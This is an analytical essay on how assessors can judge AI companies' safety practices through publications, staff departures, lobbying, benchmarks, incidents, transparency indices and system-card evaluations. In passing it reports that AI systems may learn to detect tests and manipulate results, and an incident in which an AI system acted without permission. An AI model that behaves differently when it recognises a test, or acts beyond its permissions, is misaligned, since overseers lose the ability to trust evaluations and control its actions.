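Safety research takes skilled people and computing power, so a company that publishes a lot of it is clearly spending something on it. How much can't be safely inferred from the publications, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. In December 2023, the team released a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, which looked from outside like evidence that OpenAI was keeping its pledge of computing power. According to Kahn's sources, however, a lack of computing power was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas at the time.

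Published research may also have no effect on a company's products, since publishing helps the company recruit scientists whether or not it uses their findings. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the others on existential safety because of their research and their support for outside researchers. However, the reviewers also find that none of the three has an explicit safety strategy. An assessor can better judge a company's practice by checking whether its system cards describe using its own methods on the models it sells.

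Companies seldom publish how many people work on safety, and they decide who counts as safety staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members. When the company disbanded the team, it reassigned those who remained, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Such a change lowers the number of people on a "safety" team, but it doesn't show whether they do less safety work. A company can just as easily raise the number by giving product testers a safety title.

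Departures are harder for a company to stage. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left by August 2024. A loss that large suggests that something was wrong, particularly because some of those who left gave reasons. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the team's struggle for computing power, although another disputed their claim that it had got worse after the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive.

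Safety staff also leave because a competitor pays more, a project ends or they dislike their manager. It would help to compare their departures with those from the company's other departments in the same months. Counting departures alone would make xAI look stable, because a company without a safety team has no safety staff to lose, and the Future of Life Institute finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

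Silence from former staff is weak evidence that a company behaves well. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing staff to criticise the company or disclose the ban, and those who broke the agreement risked losing their shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change the paperwork. While such terms applied, the risk of losing shares made criticism from former staff more credible than praise. An assessor should find out what former staff had to sign before interpreting their silence.

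### Legal structure and whistleblowing rules

Some companies have legal structures intended to stop investors from overruling safety concerns. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board's legal power did not determine who ran the company. Tech Brew reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board.

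Under Anthropic's framework, the company's board must approve changes to the framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Outsiders can verify that this rule exists, but they can't tell from it whether the trust has ever changed anyone's mind. A legal structure like this is expensive to set up and awkward to undo, but a careless company with obedient directors could keep it without becoming more careful.

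Whistleblowing rules have a more direct link to practice, because they make it easier for staff to report problems to someone who can act on them. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy, and even they score at or near zero on matters such as standards for investigating complaints. Anthropic's framework states that staff may report violations anonymously and that no non-disparagement clause will prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly.

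Companies' conduct often falls short of their rules. The institute's reviewers find a mismatch between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, and cite complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they had neither a substantial policy nor any reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted the clean record. That record deserves little weight, because employees may be too frightened to complain in the first place, and outsiders would probably not hear about retaliation if it happened.

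### Lobbying

A company's political conduct can reveal that it resists specific duties while praising safety in general. The institute credits Anthropic with mostly constructive engagement. It criticises OpenAI for opposing SB 53, changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and keeping a connection to the political fund Leading the Future. It finds Google largely uncooperative on policy despite public warnings from Google DeepMind's chief executive. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but his company xAI said little about most policy questions.

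A company that supports a law that would bind it shows that it is willing to give up a fair amount, but only if the law has a chance of passing. The company's interests also make this signal harder to interpret. A careful company may oppose a badly written law, and a large one may welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A company that already does everything a law requires gives up little by supporting it, though its support would at least be consistent with good practice.

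GovAI uses Anthropic's lobbying to test the company's reasons for dropping its pledge. If Anthropic cannot pause because its competitors would not, it should push hard for laws that bind them all. GovAI thinks Anthropic is doing less than its own argument implies it should, but recognises that the political climate makes progress difficult.

### Safety benchmark scores

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests, such as dangerous requests that a model should refuse. It measures behaviour directly, and anyone with access to the model can run it. However, *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared many models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with the models' general capabilities. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. A more capable model may answer questions about ethics better but be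 no less likely to help a criminal.

The Future of Life Institute still uses four sets of benchmarks in its 2026 index, but it treats good scores as a minimum standard. Its reviewers say that passing the tests amounts to "basic functionality" and that companies with strong scores still have products linked to serious harm. Benchmark results can also differ widely from a company's practices. Alibaba, for example, did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers expected and got a C- for current harms, but got an F for risk assessment because the reviewers found little evidence that it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

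Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral objects to the institute's approach. Mistral releases its models' weights and says that businesses can add whatever safety controls their uses require. A benchmark run on the model alone misses those controls, but it shows what the model will do for someone who adds none, which matters when anyone can download it.

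Benchmarks may become even less useful with future models. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results. A good score might then show little more than how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

### Reported incidents

Incidents seem closest to what a forecaster wants to know, but the number a company reports depends on how hard it looks and how much it tells. Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year. It detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those it detects. Company B has 20, detects 30% and discloses 30% of those. On average, the public hears of the following numbers:

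| | Actual incidents | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Company B | 20 | 6 | 1.8 |

Company B has twice as many incidents but reports a quarter as many. If it improved its monitoring to detect 80% of incidents and changed nothing else, its reported total would rise from 1.8 to 4.8, which newspapers might well describe as a safety crisis.

An assessor never knows either percentage. If she did, she could recover the true totals by dividing 7.2 by 0.72 and 1.8 by 0.09. If she knows only that a company reports between 5% and 80% of its incidents, 1.8 reports could mean anything from about 2 incidents to 36.

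Incidents that harm people outside the company are less vulnerable to this problem, because victims, journalists and courts can report them. The Future of Life Institute counts such cases, including a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits than an equally dangerous one with few users, and a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court decides it.

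The institute also examines how companies respond to incidents. Its reviewers lowered Alibaba's standing for an incident in which an AI system acted without permission, but credited the company with handling it properly. Giving such credit reduces the penalty for candour. An assessor could go further and count disclosed near misses in a company's favour, as evidence of monitoring, while marking it down for serious harm that outsiders discovered first. A company might then report many trivial near misses, so the assessor would need to set a minimum severity.

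### When companies know what earns points

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to measures of all kinds. Once an assessor scores a sign, companies have a reason to produce it for its own sake, and it may stop indicating what it used to.

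The inequality shows why, because scoring raises *B*, the gain from looking careful. In the earlier example, outside testing cost the careless company $15 million and would have earned it $10 million. If a better public grade brings another $6 million of business, the careless company agrees to testing as well, and the sign no longer separates careless companies from careful ones. This may still do some good, since the company has to fix what the testers find, whereas a written pledge gives it nothing to fix. But the company now has a reason to look for cheaper testers who find less. If they cut its cost to $2 million, it gets the same credit and fixes hardly anything.

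Rosenstock calls this danger "gamification", and it applies to a company's own rules as well as to outside grades. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's old framework, declaring that a model had passed a capability threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to make that declaration. An assessor who awards points for strict consequences at each threshold may strengthen that incentive, unless someone outside the company also judges when a model has passed a threshold.

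Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey already influences discussions inside the companies. He also said that more than half of them now take part, compared with almost none at first, and took this as a sign that they care. They may care, but they may also be responding because the index gives credit for answering, and filling in a questionnaire takes less work than adding a new safeguard.

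Assessors can make gaming harder by changing their questions, but then they can no longer compare one year with the next. The institute kept all 35 of its indicators in 2026 and added two, which helps it track changes but also lets companies prepare. Assessors would do better to keep the questions stable and rely more on signs that companies do not produce themselves, such as testers' own reports and court records.

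The table ranks the nine signs from most to least informative, based on how much a careless company would have to spend or risk to fake each one and how directly each reflects actual practice.

| Sign | Cost to fake | Closeness to practice | What would make it more credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | High if testers can publish freely | Close | Independent testers, full access, testing before internal use |
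| Staff departures with stated reasons | High, unless exit agreements silence people | Moderate | Comparison with other departments |
| Timely system cards | Moderate | Close for testing, weaker for safeguards | Details that outsiders can check |
| Safety research | Moderate to high | Moderate | Evidence that the company uses it on its products |
| Lobbying record | Moderate when a law could pass | Moderate | Support for duties that bind the company itself |
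| Legal structure and whistleblowing rules | Low to moderate | Moderate | Cases in which someone used them successfully |
| Reported incidents | Low, since a company can stay silent | Close if complete, otherwise misleading | Reports from victims, courts and regulators |
| Safety benchmark scores | Low to moderate | Close to the model's behaviour, distant from the company's | Tests that do not simply track capability |
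| Published promises | Very low | Distant | A date, a number and a penalty |

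## Gathering evidence and checking what companies report

If an assessor overlooks a document, the company gets the same score as if the document did not exist. Wan and colleagues have some evidence on how often this happens. For six companies in the 2025 transparency index, team members searched for information by hand, while an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the team on 13 of the 100 questions for each company, and less on 8.

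The agent did best with details scattered over many web pages, while the team did better when the work required close reading of a few long documents. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people who knew the subject had to check everything it found. Some of the extra information would not have earned a point, but a single search by hand is still weak evidence that a company has disclosed nothing, and a second search can miss the same page.

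### A procedure that others can check

The assessor should first set one cut-off date for every company. Without one, the company she assesses last gets credit for policies it published while she was assessing the others. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer 2026 edition on 3 June. It had chosen the companies partly from a public leaderboard dated 11 April. DeepSeek released its V4 model after that date, so readers know that V4 played no part in the selection.

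She also needs to decide which model to assess, because a company may document one model thoroughly and another hardly at all. Wan and colleagues use each company's flagship, judged by the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The choice of model can greatly affect a company's score. Mistral's flagship in the 2024 index was Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. In 2025 it was Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company does not release. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, partly because the model had changed.

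Next she lists the places she will search, such as company websites, code repositories, system cards, research papers and filings with regulators, and searches all of them for every company. Identical searches can still be unfair to some companies, so a Chinese speaker on Wan's team did an extra round for Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose disclosures might have been missed by searches in English. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the American and European practice of publishing voluntary policies.

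Companies edit and delete web pages, so the assessor should save a dated copy of everything she relies on. She should record the supporting passage and her reasoning beside each score, so that someone who disagrees can identify the exact judgement they dispute.

In the 2025 index, two team members separately scored all 1,300 company-question pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. Part of this agreement is due to chance, since two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have agreed on more than half. The agreement rate also measures only how consistently the two scorers judged the evidence they had, not whether that evidence was complete.

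Finally, companies should be able to correct mistakes. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores, and companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. These are large changes in an index where 11 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI, and the process benefits companies with the staff and inclination to argue. An assessor measuring only what the public could already know should accept only corrections that cite a document published before the cut-off date. The index's researchers also accept new disclosures, because they want to make companies more open as well as measure how open they are.

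### Company documents, journalism and leaks

Assessors differ on which sources to accept. Stelling and colleagues use only a company's safety framework. Wan and colleagues use what companies publish and what they write for the index. The Future of Life Institute also accepts credible news reports, benchmark results from outsiders, assessments by research organisations and answers to its own survey, though it prefers a company's own documents when they are available.

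A company can hardly dispute a quotation from its own website, but companies seldom publish their failures there. According to the institute, investigative journalists revealed practices that companies had not disclosed. In 2026 its reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Even the company may know little about how its system is used. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive about its possible role in one such strike, he said he did not know how the military had used the system.

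Press coverage is uneven, however. Reporters in San Francisco probably have more contacts at OpenAI than at Z.ai, so an assessor who counts damaging stories may reward companies for being obscure. Leaks need even more care, because an anonymous source may have a grievance or know only some of the facts. One workable rule is to use a leak only if several people with direct knowledge support it and the company has had a chance to respond. Kahn's report on OpenAI's broken promise of computing power would meet both conditions. The assessor should also mark any score that depends on a leak, so that readers can recalculate the total without it.

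### Who answers a survey

The Future of Life Institute arranges its evidence in grading sheets, one for each indicator. Each sheet explains what the indicator covers and why it matters, then sets out the evidence on each company, with survey answers marked. The sheets also list related provisions in a European code of practice and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers may use these provisions as background but do not have to grade by them.

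The survey is meant to fill gaps in the public evidence. It has 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and the institute emailed it to the nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute takes the replies as truthful but publishes them in full, which gives employees and journalists a chance to contradict them.

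Companies choose whether to reply, and a company with good answers has more reason to do so. This self-selection makes the survey hard to interpret. The five companies that replied hold the top five places in the index. They average 1.83 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while the other four average 0.58. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit and is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the survey could easily have determined their order.

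Grades for current harms offer a rough check on whether replying to the survey raises a company's grade, because they rest mainly on benchmarks and reported incidents. In that domain, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both get a C-, while Meta and DeepSeek both get a D-. The clean split between companies that replied and those that did not therefore disappears where the survey matters least. This is consistent with replying raising grades, although the domain also differs from the others in what it measures. The institute could test this directly by asking some reviewers to grade the companies without seeing the survey answers.

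### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best evidence on how much participation matters, because its researchers changed how they collected information from one edition to the next.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Developers | Seven companies; researchers for the other six |
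| Questions | 100 | The same 100 | 100, only 9 of them unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) used developers' own reports instead of searching the internet, as they had for the previous edition. They asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 agreed. On average, each developer disclosed previously non-public information on 16.6 questions, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points higher than the year before.

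The new procedure could change a company's score substantially even when the researchers assessed the same model both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 75 in about half a year. OpenAI, also assessed for the same model both times, gained one point.

These gains are real for an index of disclosure, because the public learned things it had not known, but they are a poor guide to changes in what companies do. The average score for data labour (the people who write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several developers explained that they did not use outside workers for this. Nothing suggests that these developers had changed their practice.

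The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary of results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

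They also replaced 55 of the questions and adapted another 36. Some became harder. A developer could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier, because companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, not all of them.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic followed with 46, then Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Companies earned only 15% of the points available for describing the size and make-up of their training data.

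Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Eight described how they protect model weights from theft, whereas a year earlier Wang and colleagues had found no information on this from 11 of 16 companies. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. Asking companies precise questions can therefore produce some of the evidence that an assessor later scores.

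IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the example answers that the researchers supplied for the first time in 2025. IBM may have fewer valuable secrets to protect. It says that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, while the companies thought to have used the most computing power are among the most secretive. A company with a far more expensive model might lose more by answering as many questions.

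### Why the average fell

The researchers announced the 2025 edition in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also reports a decline in transparency. Exame was more careful and warned readers that the criteria had changed. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline comes from the companies themselves.

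| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers scored | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Seven of them that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop come from a change in which companies were on the list. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged about 22. Among the seven companies that took part in the same way both times, the average hardly changed, even though many questions had become stricter. Some of their individual scores changed a lot, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

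Participation also seems to explain much of the gap between companies in the 2025 edition. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. To see how much of this is because secretive companies are less willing to write reports, Wan and colleagues compare scores on six questions about inherently public facts, such as whether anyone can download the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

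If the others had also earned three quarters as many points on the whole index, they would have averaged about 41. They averaged 25, and the 16-point gap may reflect information that only the companies could have supplied. Six questions are too few for a precise estimate, and a company that publishes its terms of use may still refuse to discuss its training data. But the comparison suggests that a forecaster should not treat xAI's 14 and OpenAI's 35 as the same kind of measurement.

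Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much data it trained on. Meta had disclosed the number and type of chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. The researchers could measure the overall change in conduct by scoring the nine companies' 2025 disclosures against the 2024 questions. They would still need to allow for the two companies, Anthropic and Mistral, that had stopped writing their own reports.

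Wan and colleagues' journal article is dated 2026 but covers the 2025 edition. The next set of scores may rise because European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers have deliberately aligned their questions with the official template. They expect the law to raise scores, but such a rise would be weak evidence of companies' willingness to disclose anything else.

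### Reading a system card

The transparency index gives a company credit for publishing its tests, but a reader of a system card also needs to know whether the tests support the company's conclusions. Separating the claim, the test, the result and the step from the result to "safe" helps the reader check this. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. It asks the model 100 questions about laboratory work, reports that the model got 59 right, and concludes that this is too few to be dangerous. Even if the count is correct, the questions may have been too easy, or 59 right answers on good questions may be enough to make the model dangerous.

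When a company reports an evaluation, the result is usually the easiest part to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on eight models and compared its scores with those the developers had reported. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
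|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error, a measure of how far its own score might be off by chance:

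*z* = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

For GPT-5 this is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant, and no model came close. But the standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so a company could exaggerate a score by about 4 points, or in some cases 6, before the test would catch it. Six of the seven companies that reported their own results gave slightly higher scores than Epoch AI found. The average difference across all seven is 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

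This is reassuring about one well-known benchmark that anyone with access to the models can run. It may not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities, many of which are private. On those tests, companies also have the opposite incentive, to report scores that are too low, because a high score may oblige them to add expensive safeguards.

### How testing can understate a model's abilities

A company can get a low score for its model without misreporting anything if it tests the model badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough attempts. If the testers do this poorly, the score understates what a determined user could achieve with the model.

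*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. Meta tested a model's hacking ability and concluded that it was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the model still was not dangerous, but that Meta's tests gave the company no good reason to conclude that. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24 on part of a benchmark for AI research skills, while METR had earlier measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman thinks it should explain why.

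The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave models a single attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A single attempt may be the right measure when a failure would expose an attacker, but a user who can check the answers can keep trying.

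Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The cases show that poor elicitation can change a result enormously, but not how often it does.

### From a test result to "safe"

Stein-Perlman read what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. He found that the companies mostly fail to explain why the results indicate that a model is safe, even though the models often seem to do well on the tests. For instance, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would have worried it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed tests on two of three simulated networks. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on the three networks but gave no scores.

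Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, studied the same problem more formally. They used STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write, to assess how the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described chemical and biological tests. STREAM's criteria include whether a company states how many questions a test has, how human experts scored and which result would rule out a danger.

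Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, but only one made the first assessment of Gemini's tests. All three researchers then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object. They rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one model card gave some or all of the information STREAM asks for, and for eight of those, at least one card gave all of it. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

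None of the cards met the other seven criteria. No company published an example question from its tests or a full account of its elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. A company worried that its questions could help an attacker can black out the sensitive words, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication. It can also show the details to an independent expert, who can then confirm publicly that the company tested the model properly.

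One example from Reed and colleagues shows how much a missing comparison can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it looked somewhat better than they did. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison on one test, about virology, favors Gemini because the human scores came from a harder version. Even so, readers of the original chart would have had little idea that Gemini was near expert level.

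The study covers only three cards, which were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers believe reporting has generally improved over the years. STREAM also checks how well a company describes a test, so a company could meet every criterion with a test that measures the wrong thing.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' lenient thresholds. He argued that current tests do not require a model to remember things over a long project or to keep learning, so a model that does well on them may still be of little use to a real attacker. This argument is reasonable and may explain why some companies were not alarmed by expert-level scores. But a company that relies on it should state it in the system card, where outsiders can challenge it. The same reader agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem. Stein-Perlman is unsure how much the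 tests matter, because he doubts that the results influence companies' decisions much.

### One claim, step by step

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 contains a claim that an assessor can examine. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Models able to provide that help would have fallen into its high-risk category, so OpenAI was also claiming that o3 could not yet provide it.

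An outside assessor should first establish what OpenAI's claim means. It concerns meaningful help to novices with known threats, but OpenAI did not say how much help is meaningful. The four tests OpenAI reported do not match the claim closely. They covered biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so they show what the model knows rather than what a novice could do with it. A closer test would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another and compare how well the two groups perform a harmless but similar task.

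Test scores can also hide differences between models. On a virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, because SecureBio published it after the system card came out. But the easier version may have been close to its ceiling, so the equal scores could not show that the two models were equally capable. OpenAI said that scores on one of the four tests were approaching the maximum, and o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three.

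OpenAI did not explain how it got from these results to "on the cusp", or what score would have put o3 above the threshold. Its conclusion may have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding an inexperienced person through it. The assessor can credit OpenAI for running the tests and publishing the scores, but not for showing that o3 was below the threshold. She also should not conclude from the missing explanation that o3 was above it.

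## Scoring what a company does not disclose

OpenAI's system card for o3 left out one step of an argument, but on many indicators a company publishes nothing. The assessor still has to enter something in her table, and her choice depends on how she interprets the lack of disclosure.

Wang and colleagues had to make this choice hundreds of times when they checked the eight promises that 16 companies had made to the White House. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the promises. As evidence, they accepted only what the companies said about themselves, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%. Apple came last with four, or 13%, though it had signed a year later than the first group.

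### What a zero meant

Of the eight promises, the one to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. It has three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues call this average "systemically poor performance" in their abstract. But a zero means only that there was not enough public evidence, so the low average does not by itself show that security is poor. The reasons they give for individual scores show how many different situations a zero can cover.

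| Company | What the researchers found on weight security | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Nothing relevant | 0 of 3 |
| Cohere | A general security standard, and a rule limiting access to cloud infrastructure to staff who need it, but nothing specific to weights | 0 of 3 |
| IBM | Security services that it sells to clients, with no clear statement that it uses them for its own models | 0 of 3 |
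| Meta | A stated intention to detect insider threats, without evidence that it does | 0 of 3 |
| Palantir | Apparently no frontier models to protect | 0 of 3 in the text, 3 of 3 in the table of scores |

Cohere's rule on cloud access makes it somewhat more likely that it also limits access to its weights. Readers can infer less from Adobe's silence, but both companies get the same score. Partial evidence also made no difference to Salesforce's score for red teaming. The company reported 19 internal exercises but got a zero for them because it did not say whether they covered the risks named in the promise.

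Some companies may have received zeros because the researchers missed a relevant document. The researchers say their sources are not exhaustive, because companies take documents down or bury them deep in their websites. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and at first disagreed on 117, an agreement rate of 75.6%. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises and uneven documentation. When a zero depends on whether a passage is good enough, other scorers might have awarded the point.

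A company's score can depend on how an assessor treats indicators that do not apply to it. The paper's text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero for weight security, but the table gives it full marks by default. The average weight security score for all 16 companies is 17% with Palantir at zero and 23% with Palantir at full marks. Without Palantir, it is 18%. Palantir's own total changes more, from 37% with zero for weight security to 47% with full marks. Both totals include four points that Palantir gets by default for watermarking, because its main products generate no images or sound. If an assessor left out all seven indicators that do not apply, Palantir would have 7 points out of 23, or 30%.

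The same default helped make watermarking the best-scoring promise, with an average of 92%. Among the eight companies whose models do generate images or sound, the average was 84%.

### The case for zero and the security objection

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. A company may therefore have kept a promise without publishing evidence that it did. They still consider public evidence the right test, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also think it is fairer to rely on the companies' own publications, since each company then controls its own score.

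They answer companies that cite security by pointing out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose as much. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI described an internal service that controls access to its weights. This answer is convincing for disclosing that a safeguard exists, because a thief learns little from hearing that OpenAI controls access. A list of the machines that hold the weights would help a thief a lot, but none of the indicators requires one.

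A company that has no safeguard has a different security reason to stay silent, because admitting the gap would invite an attack. An assessor who hears "we cannot discuss security" therefore cannot tell a well-protected company from a badly protected one, although only the well-protected company could safely say in one sentence whether it has the safeguard.

The question matters less for companies that let anyone download their main models, such as Meta and IBM, which Wan and colleagues class as developers of open models. The promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so these companies need to guard the weights of those models before release but have little reason to afterwards.

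Under the study's rule, a company receives no point whether it stays silent about a safeguard or admits it has none, so admitting the gap gains it nothing. But evidence of harmful conduct does not remove a point the company has already earned. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

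A score of zero is fair if the question is whether a company has shown the public that it kept its promise. But the paper's title asks whether companies "make good" on their commitments, and many of the zeros are too harsh for that question.

How harsh it is to score silence as zero depends on the indicator. Eight companies scored zero on promising to reward outsiders who report flaws. Such a reward works only if people hear about it, so a company that doesn't mention one probably has no open programme. Cohere is a partial exception, since it runs an invitation-only programme but published too little about it to earn the point. In studies of safety frameworks, the meaning of a zero can be even clearer. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, because the promise is missing from their frameworks.

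### Four ways to fill an empty cell

When a company does not disclose an answer, an assessor can score the indicator as zero, leave it out, estimate the answer, or report the range of scores that the possible answers would give. This choice can determine which company scores higher, as an invented example shows.

An assessor rates two companies on ten yes-or-no indicators. She finds evidence on six indicators for company A, which meets four of them, and on nine for company B, which meets five.

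| Treatment of silence | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 4 of 10 = 40% | 5 of 10 = 50% | B |
| Leave the indicator out | 4 of 6 = 67% | 5 of 9 = 56% | A |
| Estimate that half the missing answers are yes | 6 of 10 = 60% | 5.5 of 10 = 55% | A |
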